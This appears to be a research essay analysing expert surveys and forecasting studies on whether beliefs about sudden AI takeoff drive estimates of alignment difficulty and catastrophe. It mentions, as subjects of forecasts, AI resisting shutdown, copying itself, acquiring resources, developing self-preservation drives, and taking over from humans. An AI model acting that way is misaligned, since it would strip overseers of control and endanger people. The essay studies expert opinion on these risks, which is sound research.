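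Other figures in the paper suggest that this is what happened. The correlation between the dimension for when AI arrives and the dimension for who develops it is 0.993, far higher than is normal for opinions on two such loosely related subjects. The timing dimension averages ratings for under 20 years, 20 to 40 years, and over 40 years. If each person's three probabilities had added up to 100%, everyone would have scored exactly 33 for likelihood, and the score couldn't have correlated with anything. The actual average ratings add up to 151%, and those for the four takeoffs add up to 188%, because Kilian and colleagues told participants to rate each condition separately. As a result, people's scores differ only in how high their ratings were overall.

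Another part of the analysis treats fast and slow takeoff as separate conditions. A clustering algorithm grouped fast takeoff with power-seeking AI, an arms race and weaker safety coordination between companies, and put cooperation and strong governance in the other cluster. This is closer to the link between fast takeoff and pessimism that we are trying to explain. However, the algorithm used both impact and likelihood ratings, and the clusters match the impact ratings almost perfectly. The conditions in fast takeoff's cluster have average impacts above 50, and nearly all those in the other cluster are below it. The algorithm may have found only that participants consider fast takeoff and the conditions grouped with it harmful, which doesn't mean that people who think a fast takeoff is *likely* also think power-seeking is likely.

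Kilian and colleagues could probably settle this from their original responses. They could take each person's likelihood ratings for fast takeoff and goal misalignment, subtract that person's average rating across all 47 conditions from both, and correlate the results. With 79 people, they could detect a correlation of about 0.22 or more.

### Comparing groups instead of people

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how good or bad AI that could do most human jobs would be for humanity in the long run, and how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

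| Group | Responses | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% | 6% |

The groups that gave a fast takeoff a higher probability also gave catastrophe a higher probability. Across the four rows, the correlation between the two-year figure and catastrophe is 0.98. But this is based on four points, and it describes groups. Within each group, people who expected a fast takeoff could have been no more worried than the others, or even less worried. Müller and Bostrom had each person's answers to both questions, but they published the results by group and did not report the correlation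 among individuals.

The groups differ in many ways that could produce both beliefs. The two more worried groups were attendees at conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and one of those conferences was partly about the risks of general AI. The attendees had chosen the subject and then spent days hearing about it together. They also responded at much higher rates (65% and 49%) than the most-cited authors (29%) and the Greek association (10%).

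The groups may also have thought about intelligence differently. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among people from the conferences on general AI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, but none of the most-cited authors did. Someone who believes that copying the brain's design would be enough might well expect a fast takeoff once it worked. However, Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlations between the approaches people chose and their later forecasts. This is weak evidence against a shared underlying view of that kind, because choosing from a list of research methods is a crude measure of how someone thinks about intelligence.

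The conference-goers in the first row gave an extremely good outcome a 28% chance on average, compared with 20% among the most-cited authors. They thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both more likely, as one would expect from people who believe AI will become very powerful very quickly. Any future survey should therefore ask about good outcomes as well, since expecting a jump may lead people to expect extreme outcomes of both kinds rather than make them more pessimistic.

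### Estimates for slow and rapid progress

Recent forecasting panels take a more direct approach, asking each person to estimate the risk under different assumptions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

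In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

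| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are close to the quantities *s* and *h* in the earlier formula, but they concern speed rather than a jump. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This is the clearest survey evidence of a direct path, since the forecasters gave both the numbers and the mechanism. However, that mechanism doesn't require a discontinuity.

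The effect is large as a ratio but small in percentage points. If two people accept the 2100 figures and consider only these two scenarios, but one gives rapid progress a probability of 80% and the other 20%, their overall estimates would be 8.4% and 3.6%. That difference of under five points is far too small to explain why some people put catastrophe at 90% and others at 10%. The panel's numbers are lower than most catastrophe estimates because its definition leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. But even multiplying both estimates by four would leave them only 19 points apart.

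A conditional estimate may reflect more than the direct effect of a faster takeoff. Someone who imagines that AI has surpassed the best humans by 2030 might infer that intelligence was simpler than they had thought, and become less hopeful about alignment for that reason. Part of the fivefold difference would then come from a changed view of intelligence rather than from having less time. The scenarios also differ in how capable AI is in 2030, not just in how fast it got there.

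The institute's highlights give only medians, which don't show whether the individuals who expect rapid progress also give higher estimates of catastrophe. The panelists' individual answers could show this, since they answer questions about both. *Introducing LEAP*, the 2025 announcement, reports that the average expert gives rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, though one reader argued that it misreported the answers to that question. If that reader is right, anyone who correlates the two answers should first check what the experts thought they were estimating.

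METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a smaller pilot with the same institute, which looked more closely at how AI might speed up its own development. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted this acceleration and its effects on society. With 18 people, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.4, so the pilot can't show whether beliefs about takeoff and risk go together, though it may help researchers write better questions.

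Interviews can uncover reasons that a questionnaire would miss. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers from leading AI companies and others who had published on AI that improves itself. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research and where people disagree about an intelligence explosion. The researchers were divided on the risks and on whether an explosion is possible. The study chose participants with diverse perspectives, which is sensible for mapping a disagreement. But this means we can't use the share of interviewees who both expect a sudden takeoff and are pessimistic about alignment to estimate the share among AI researchers generally.

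### A survey that could settle the question

A better survey would ask every question of both machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers, some of whom answered a 2020 survey about how AI might cause a catastrophe. The two groups would have to be analyzed separately, since pooling them could produce a correlation simply because one group holds both beliefs more often. This may have happened with Müller and Bostrom's four groups.

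The questions about the two beliefs could look like this:

- **Jump.** How likely is it that, within some three-month period, the best AI will improve by as much as the earlier trend would have delivered in ten years?
- **Speed.** Once AI can do nearly all economically useful mental work, how long will it take to become far better than the best humans at all of it?
- **Alignment difficulty.** If developers had ten years to prepare, how likely is it that they could make such an AI reliably pursue what they intend?
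- **Catastrophe.** How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control? How likely if there is a jump, and how likely if the same progress takes the same number of years without one?

The alignment question should specify how much preparation time to assume. Otherwise, people who expect a fast takeoff will call alignment hard when they only mean that there won't be enough time to solve it.

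The survey would then need several questions on each of the three candidate roots that shouldn't mention takeoff or danger. For the compact core, respondents could say whether a textbook could explain how to build a machine that learns any job a person can learn. For the evolution analogy, they could say how much we can learn about machines from the gap between chimpanzees and humans and, separately, from contraception. For trust in deep learning, they could say how much weight they give to smooth trends, sudden gains, good behaviour and bad behaviour. A few questions about unrelated dangers would cover general pessimism, and a few about how people first came across AI risk would cover group membership.

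The analysis would compare people who give the same answers about the roots. With a single root, the correlation that remains between takeoff and catastrophe is

(*a* − *b* × *c*) ÷ √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)),

where *a* is the original correlation between takeoff and catastrophe, *b* is the correlation between the root and takeoff, and *c* is the correlation between the root and catastrophe. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.5. The remaining correlation is 0.14, so the root accounts for most of the original one. With three roots, a regression that includes all of them does the same job. About 400 respondents would be enough to detect a remaining correlation of 0.14 four times out of five.

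Poor questions about the root would make this analysis misleading. If 40% of the variation in people's answers about the root is noise, the estimates of *b* and *c* will be 0.46 and 0.39, and the remaining correlation will be 0.27. An analyst would then credit takeoff beliefs with almost twice their real share. Each root therefore needs several questions, so that the analyst can estimate the noise from how well each person's answers agree and correct for it.

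Controlling for the shared views that might underlie both beliefs still can't show which belief came first, and it would hide any effect that takeoff beliefs have on risk estimates by changing those views. An experiment within the survey would address both problems. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would read a short argument, unrelated to the shared views, against a sudden takeoff, for example that a chip shortage would slow any AI that tried to improve itself. The other half would read something irrelevant of the same length. If the first group gave an average probability of 40% for a sudden takeoff and 27% for catastrophe, and the second group gave 50% and 30%, then lowering the takeoff estimate by ten points would lower the catastrophe estimate by three.

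We can check that figure against respondents' own statements of how much a jump would raise the risk of catastrophe. If they say 30 points, their catastrophe estimates should fall by three points, by the earlier formula. If their estimates don't move when their belief in a jump does, they probably didn't arrive at their pessimism the way they say they did.

The experiment would need roughly 920 people in each half to detect a three-point difference, because catastrophe estimates in the AI Impacts survey have a standard deviation of about 23 points. Asking everyone for their estimates both before and after the reading would reduce this to under 200 if most people's numbers barely change, though people who have just written down a number may be reluctant to revise it. AI Impacts has twice recruited more than 1,500 researchers, so either version is feasible. The survey could also test the reverse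 path by having a third group of similar size read an argument that alignment is easier than it looks, with no mention of takeoff, and checking whether they then think a jump is less likely.

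## Patterns across many beliefs, and general pessimism as an explanation

A survey like that would ask about dangers unrelated to AI because both beliefs might come from a general pessimism that has little to do with AI. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suggests that people may first decide how bad things look and then answer questions about takeoff, alignment and governance to match. Someone might then expect a sudden takeoff mainly because it is the more frightening answer.

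### A puzzle from climate research

Heninger got the idea from a survey about geoengineering, which is large-scale intervention in the climate, such as scattering sunlight to cool the planet. The survey covered 723 climate experts from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). Experts who feared severe damage and had little faith in emission cuts were less supportive of geoengineering than the others. In *The future of geoengineering*, one of the two researchers who ran the survey recalls expecting the opposite.

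Heninger offers the guess that the experts were expressing an overall feeling. Someone who feels that the climate is doomed will say that the damage will be severe, that emission cuts are failing, and that geoengineering won't help either.

But experts who expected large damage in their *own* country were more open to geoengineering. If general pessimism explained all the answers, they should also have tended to reject it. So at least some experts seem to have thought about the questions separately.

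Heninger's commenters also suggested explanations that don't involve mood. One was that the most worried experts usually prefer another solution, such as cutting emissions, and geoengineering competes with it. Another commenter pointed out that opposing a technology is different from doubting it, and suspected that some experts oppose geoengineering because it might work well enough to take the pressure off polluters. The commenter rated this reply as about 30% sophistry. Similarly, a person who wants researchers to solve alignment might talk down regulation because they prefer their own solution.

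### Heninger's case for AI

Heninger mentions two related biases. In the halo effect, one good or bad belief about a person or brand influences unrelated judgements about them. In mood affiliation, people respond to an argument according to how it changes the mood around a subject. He thinks the general factor of doom is less emotional than either, because people who rely on it can give detailed arguments for futures in which nearly everything goes badly.

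He is suspicious of how uniform those futures are. He expects most real problems to go surprisingly badly in some ways and surprisingly well in others. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, scientists designed a good vaccine in two days, but public health agencies followed politics more than he had expected.

He lists nine questions to which AI pessimists might all give gloomy answers. They cover when AGI will arrive, how sudden takeoff will be, how fragile good values are, how hard it is to teach an AI values or make it accept correction, whether small failures will come before catastrophic ones, how likely extinction is if alignment remains unsolved, and how hard good regulation is to design and to enforce. He has the impression that many people's answers are correlated, but admits that he has no good evidence for this. He found no such pattern in the AI Impacts answers he checked, but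 those came from machine learning researchers, and his hypothesis is about people who work on AI safety.

Heninger also proposes marking each of the nine answers "doomy" or "not doomy" at random and trying to write a plausible future that fits. There are 512 combinations. If a large share of them make sense, it is odd for so many people to choose the one in which everything is bad. This holds only if the other combinations are also reasonably likely, which depends on how the nine questions are connected.

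### Which beliefs ought to go together

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that some of these answers should be heavily correlated, since early AGI and a fast takeoff both leave people less time to prepare and fix mistakes. He was surprised that people's views on timing, takeoff and catastrophe didn't seem more closely related.

Kokotajlo also thinks the timing of AGI and the speed of takeoff affect each other in two opposite ways. If AGI takes relatively little computing power to train, it will arrive sooner and developers will cover the remaining distance faster, so early AGI goes with a fast takeoff. But a slow takeoff can also bring AGI forward, because useful early systems speed up research. He expects the first effect to be stronger. Someone whose answers came from general pessimism would have no reason to consider the second.

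Another commenter, Richard Korzekwa, described a single view that could produce many gloomy answers. On this view, AGI is something that current research will fall into by default, with little warning. That would make a person pessimistic about timing, takeoff, alignment, the consequences of failing on the first try, and coordination between governments or companies. But Korzekwa couldn't see why it should also produce four other beliefs that pessimists often hold:

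- Early AI disasters won't improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Someone will pour resources into AGI even if others try seriously to prevent it.
- Narrow AI hardly matters strategically.
- Computing power will almost certainly keep getting cheaper at about the present rate.

Kokotajlo basically agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with views on timing and takeoff. He wanted someone to measure the actual correlation to find out how strong the bias is. Korzekwa noted that a broader view that anything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, could partly explain the second list. People can nearly always find a broader view that links two beliefs after the fact, so for a fair test, researchers have to name the unconnected beliefs before collecting answers.

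The commenter leogao answered all nine questions and attributed the correlation between the answers to one underlying model of AI. Leogao leans towards short timelines, mostly assumes a fast takeoff, and puts the chance of extinction above 90% if alignment remains unsolved. But leogao doesn't expect teaching an AI values to be hard, and thinks good regulation would be relatively easy to design, though hard to enforce. Those exceptions fit someone reasoning from a model, since general pessimism would probably have made those answers gloomy too. However, this is only one person, replying to a post that had just questioned whether people think about these things separately.

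### Looking for correlations that shouldn't exist

Correlated answers to Heninger's nine questions wouldn't be enough to show general pessimism, because a coherent model could also produce them. Comparisons are useful only where the two explanations predict different results.

| Pair of expectations | If general pessimism drives the answers | If a model of AI drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff; hard alignment | Positive correlation | Positive correlation |
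| Sudden takeoff; nuclear war between today's powers | Positive correlation | Roughly none |
| Takeover by one dominant AI project; ruinous competition between many | Positive correlation | Negative correlation |

The last pair may be the most informative, because a person who expects a sudden takeoff to leave one project far ahead should worry less about a contest between many equally strong ones. Someone answering out of general pessimism would rate both as likely.

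General pessimism would also have to correlate strongly with both beliefs to explain the pairing by itself. If nothing else links two beliefs, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with pessimism. Suppose pessimism correlates at 0.5 with catastrophe estimates but only at 0.2 with expecting a jump, because a jump isn't good or bad in itself. The two beliefs would then correlate at only 0.1. For them to correlate at 0.4, pessimism would have to correlate at about 0.63 with each, if it correlated equally with both.

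A 2022 forecasting tournament comes closest to this test. Superforecasters and experts on various risks spent four months estimating the dangers from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for the other two.

This fits general pessimism, but there are at least three other explanations. A person who expects powerful AI may think it will help terrorists design pathogens, which connects two of the dangers. People also differ in how willing they are to write down tiny numbers. When the researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thinks the wording mattered less to tournament participants, who had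 more settled views or more practice with probabilities. Finally, the experts were generally more worried than the superforecasters, with a median estimate of 20% for a global catastrophe by 2100 compared with 9%, so combining the two groups could produce some of the correlation.

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. So even if general pessimism raised all of the experts' estimates, beliefs specific to AI probably accounted for part of the gap. The correlation is also evidence only about people's attitude to danger. General pessimism would have to explain their expectations of takeoff too, and nuclear and biological estimates don't measure those. If people who gave high nuclear estimates also expected a sudden AI takeoff, that would be much better evidence for general pessimism as an explanation.

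Participants who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions, even though they disagreed about extinction. One reader of the results suggested personality as the cause, since neurotic people might simply assume that the world is dangerous. But someone who believes in a compact core could also agree with everyone else about the next few years and disagree about what comes later, as Yudkowsky and Christiano found when they looked for something to bet on.

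### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for clusters in the beliefs of 111 AI experts, mostly academics. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on common objections to AI safety concerns, extracted with Claude from 42 interviews with AI experts.

Field then calculated the correlations between answers, selected the statements with the strongest correlations, and linked any two whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. This produced two viewpoints. People with the "controllable tool" viewpoint think that AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" viewpoint expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control,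 and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

These beliefs are logically connected. A tool without goals won't resist being switched off, and an AI that people can always switch off is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. We would therefore expect these clusters from people with a coherent view of AI, even without a general factor of doom. The method also can't show that experts fall into two separate camps, because the same statements would still correlate if everyone were spread evenly along a single scale from "tool" to "agent".

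None of the nine statements is about takeoff, so the survey can't show whether people with the agent viewpoint expect a jump. But the average ratings by profession suggest that a person's picture of AI doesn't explain all of their concern:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
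| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Safety researchers and academics are 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated, but only about 0.4 apart on self-preservation drives, a belief that is supposed to define the agent viewpoint. They differ much more on whether existing methods can produce AGI, which isn't a statement about danger. But fewer than a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, so a few different answers could noticeably change their averages.

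Across the whole sample, answers to the statement about AI welfare barely correlated with answers to the others, making it the least connected belief in the survey. This is some evidence that people weren't just answering as members of a camp. However, safety researchers agreed with the statement more than the other groups did. They might have picked up this view from colleagues or reached it by spending more time thinking about what future AIs will be like.

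Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 15% of people who were familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AIs more capable than their overseers, thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read that literature. Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. The passages made little difference to respondents' beliefs. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and years of reading might change beliefs more than a few minutes does.

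### Who ends up in the sample

The February 2026 survey with the 25% median risk estimate covered leaders in the field who were due to attend a summit on existential risk. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, their risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and their median date for AGI was 2033. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. With 59 respondents, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eighteen.

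The survey didn't ask about takeoff, so it tests general pessimism as an explanation more than it tests the link between expecting a sudden takeoff and being pessimistic about alignment. If general pessimism strongly influenced every answer, the people who expected AGI soonest should have been clearly the most worried. The weak correlation between the two counts against that explanation, unless selection into the sample weakened the correlation.

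Suppose that among 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect a sudden AI takeoff and 200 think alignment is very hard, and that the two beliefs are unrelated. Everyone who holds either belief goes into AI safety, along with one in ten of the others.

| | All researchers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a jump and hard alignment | 40 | 40 |
| Expects only a jump | 160 | 160 |
| Expects only hard alignment | 160 | 160 |
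| Expects neither | 640 | 64 |

Among all researchers, 20% of those who expect a jump think alignment is very hard, and so do 20% of those who don't. Among safety researchers, the figures are 20% and 71%. Most of the safety researchers who don't expect a jump went into the field because they thought alignment was hard, so the two beliefs look negatively related in this group.

Selection can also hide a real link. Suppose instead that 100 people hold both beliefs, 100 expect only a jump, 100 expect only hard alignment, and 700 expect neither. Half of those who expect a jump then think alignment is very hard, compared with an eighth of everyone else. If people go into AI safety at the same rates as before, 50% of safety researchers who expect a jump think alignment is very hard, compared with 59% of other safety researchers. A survey of the field would find no sign that people who expect a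 jump are more pessimistic.

A similar effect may have weakened the correlation at the summit. One reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. Those who become leaders anyway probably think the danger is unusually great, while people who expect AGI in a few years may attend even if they think the risk is only moderate. The link between expecting AGI early and expecting high risk could then be stronger among AI researchers in general than among these 59.

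Jan Kulveit, who wrote about continuity assumptions, raised a different objection, commenting that the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of views. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter named several other clusters, including those around MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of the listed clusters were decently represented.

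If MIRI's cluster was one of those missing from the survey, adding a takeoff question wouldn't have helped much, because a survey can't detect a strong link between two beliefs if most of the people who hold both didn't take part. Inviting a large MIRI group could cause the opposite problem, a strong correlation that comes only from pooling two groups.

### Learning both beliefs from the same people

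Kulveit also described how a group can come to agree when organisers invite people who share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by some of the group's most respected members, poll them, and then report that leaders agree. He said several widely read memos had promoted work on the risk of humans using AI to seize power. In the survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that problem.

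One organiser replied that Kulveit had described a real effect but exaggerated it. Attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, many people had thought about these questions long before, and many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organisers could check the memos' influence by comparing people who answered before reading them with people who answered afterwards. If the two groups wanted the same things, the memos probably had little influence.

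Similarly, a newcomer may adopt a respected researcher's views on both takeoff and alignment, and only later learn the arguments for each. Selection can produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mind, because people who already hold both beliefs look for others who agree with them.

The 2022 tournament is mild evidence that discussion alone doesn't bring people's views closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants discussed the risks for four months and could earn money by persuading others, but neither side moved the other much. Karger and colleagues think this is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, while others blamed the slow written discussions. But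 most of the arguments were between strangers, and people may well be more open to the views of colleagues they admire.

People can also be wrong about what their group thinks. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but believed that their community did. Newcomers who copy the apparent consensus could therefore adopt a belief that few of their colleagues hold. But these researchers kept their own view despite thinking that most of their colleagues disagreed, which suggests that the pressure to conform was not overwhelming, at least on that question.

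The best way to identify group influence might be to compare communities whose leading members combine the beliefs differently. For example, some newcomers learn about AI risk mainly from Yudkowsky and others mainly from Christiano. Researchers could ask both groups about takeoff and catastrophe before they join and again two years later. If newcomers move towards their community's position on both questions, including those who can't explain how one bears on the other, they probably learned the two beliefs together. If they already held the same combination before joining, selection would be the better explanation.

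## Whether catastrophe estimates move when takeoff beliefs change

When two people disagree about AI risk, they usually also differ in temperament, training and friends, and any of these could explain why only one of them expects both a sudden takeoff and a catastrophe. Most of these stay the same when one person changes their mind. If someone stops expecting a sudden takeoff and their catastrophe estimate then drops, a gloomy temperament can't explain the drop, because they had the same temperament before.

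Something else may have changed both beliefs, though. A year of working with language models that improve smoothly and mostly follow instructions could make someone doubt both a sudden takeoff and a catastrophe. The order in which the beliefs changed is also weak evidence, because people often announce a change of mind long after it happened.

The size of a change in someone's catastrophe estimate can help show whether their new view of takeoff explains it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% after a jump and 10% on a smooth path. If their probability of a jump falls from 60% to 20%, their overall estimate of catastrophe should fall from 34% to 18%. If the overall estimate falls to 5% instead, their new view of takeoff can't fully explain the drop, because even certainty of smooth progress would leave them at 10%. They must also have become more optimistic about the smooth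 path.

### Safety researchers in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). In one scenario, named "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Among respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field.

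The respondents estimated how likely each scenario was *if* AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so their answers describe how they divided up the risk, not how large they thought it was. We therefore can't conclude from these answers that the field stopped expecting a sudden takeoff and became less worried. Suppose a researcher once gave an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, with half of that coming from a fast takeover by one AI. The researcher still gives the fast takeover 5%, but now sees another 15% coming from war, misuse and AIs that gain influence gradually. The takeover's share of the risk has dropped from a half to a quarter, while the researcher's estimate of the total risk has doubled.

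Clarke and colleagues similarly caution that respondents may have lowered their estimates because other scenarios now seem more likely to happen first, not because a fast takeoff seems less plausible. They also note that nearly all of these other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who entered the field in 2013 had few other scenarios to consider and could hardly avoid lowering their estimate once others became prominent.

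The scenario also combines several beliefs. A respondent could have lowered their estimate of its probability because they now expected many AIs to share power, or because they had more faith in alignment methods, without changing their mind about takeoff speed.

Two of the other scenarios come from an essay by Christiano. In one, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose influence over the future. In the other, many AIs learn in training to seek influence and later fail catastrophically. The median respondent assigned half of the risk to these two scenarios and the fast takeover combined. So respondents were still very worried about misaligned AI in 2020, and many may have come to worry about a slower catastrophe instead of a sudden one. If their total risk estimates stayed about the same, that would count against the idea that takeoff beliefs strongly and directly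 affect catastrophe estimates, but respondents weren't asked whether their totals had changed. The 69% also relies on respondents' memories of their earlier views, and the median respondent rated their confidence in their current estimates at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to spend eight weeks finding out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

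This kind of study is called an adversarial collaboration. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's views, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants then made quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four more.

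The groups barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. Such stubbornness isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars from other collaborations were asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

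Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three credited governments and the public for starting to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive. This lowered the estimate because Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a near-total and practically permanent collapse as a catastrophe. It wouldn't have lowered an estimate that included permanent loss of control.

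None of the six mentioned takeoff, and the stated reasons were mostly about how society would respond. A person's catastrophe estimate can therefore change while their takeoff beliefs apparently stay the same. But nobody reported changing their mind about takeoff, so these cases can't show how doing so would have affected their estimates.

### Whether takeoff explained the gap

The question that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of this would come from concerned participants becoming less concerned if the evaluators found no such abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

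Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask directly about a discontinuity, but three of their questions come close to asking about takeoff. Here are each group's median answers, with the "if not" figures calculated from participants' other estimates:

| Event | Group | Probability of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, an AI writes better AI software without being asked and deploys it without permission | Concerned | 10% | 30% | 21% |
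| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| By 2030, the computing power needed to match the best AI in some major field falls 100-fold within a month | Concerned | 15% | 32% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| By 2070, the world economy grows more than 15% in a year | Concerned | 43% | 26% | 20% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

Both groups saw the 100-fold fall as a sign that AI could improve itself, and nearly everyone thought it would be bad news. So takeoff beliefs seem to affect catastrophe estimates directly in both groups, but the effect is small. If the concerned participants kept their conditional estimates but adopted the sceptics' probability for each event, their overall estimate would fall by about 0.7 points for the self-written software, 1.2 for the 100-fold fall and 2.6 for the rapid growth. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's probabilities, none of the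 three changes would raise their estimate by as much as 0.2 points. Either way, more than 85% of the gap between the groups would remain.

These calculations are rough because each median may come from a different person. They probably also understate the effect of takeoff beliefs, because someone who expects a sudden takeoff in 2045 would answer no to both 2030 questions and still be very worried about it.

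Participants also disagreed about economic growth in a way the medians don't show. Ten of the 22 said growth above 15% would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people had managed to control powerful AI.

The groups' longer-term forecasts differed more clearly. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that AI couldn't do, slow progress in robotics, and long delays in adopting new systems. Rosenberg and colleagues list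 the main causes of the disagreement as how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in all relevant areas, how often AIs will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

So takeoff speed was part of the explanation. Some of the link between speed and catastrophe estimates arises because the question has a deadline. Suppose two people both think there is a 30% chance that AI's rise to dominance will end terribly, but one expects that rise by 2045 and the other not until 2450. If they are asked about catastrophe by 2100, the first will answer close to 30% and the second close to zero, even though they agree about how hard alignment is.

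Participants estimated the chance of at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group's median was 35% for the years before 2100 and 40% for the next thousand years, while the sceptics' medians were 7.6% and 30%. Much of the sceptics' apparent optimism may therefore be an expectation that the danger will come later. But the list of outcomes is much broader than extinction, so the two groups could still disagree about the chance of extinction over a thousand years.

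### How far to trust imagined changes of mind

Apart from the actual changes over the eight weeks, all of this evidence consists of people's predictions about how they would react, which may be wrong. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of growing attention from policymakers and the public.

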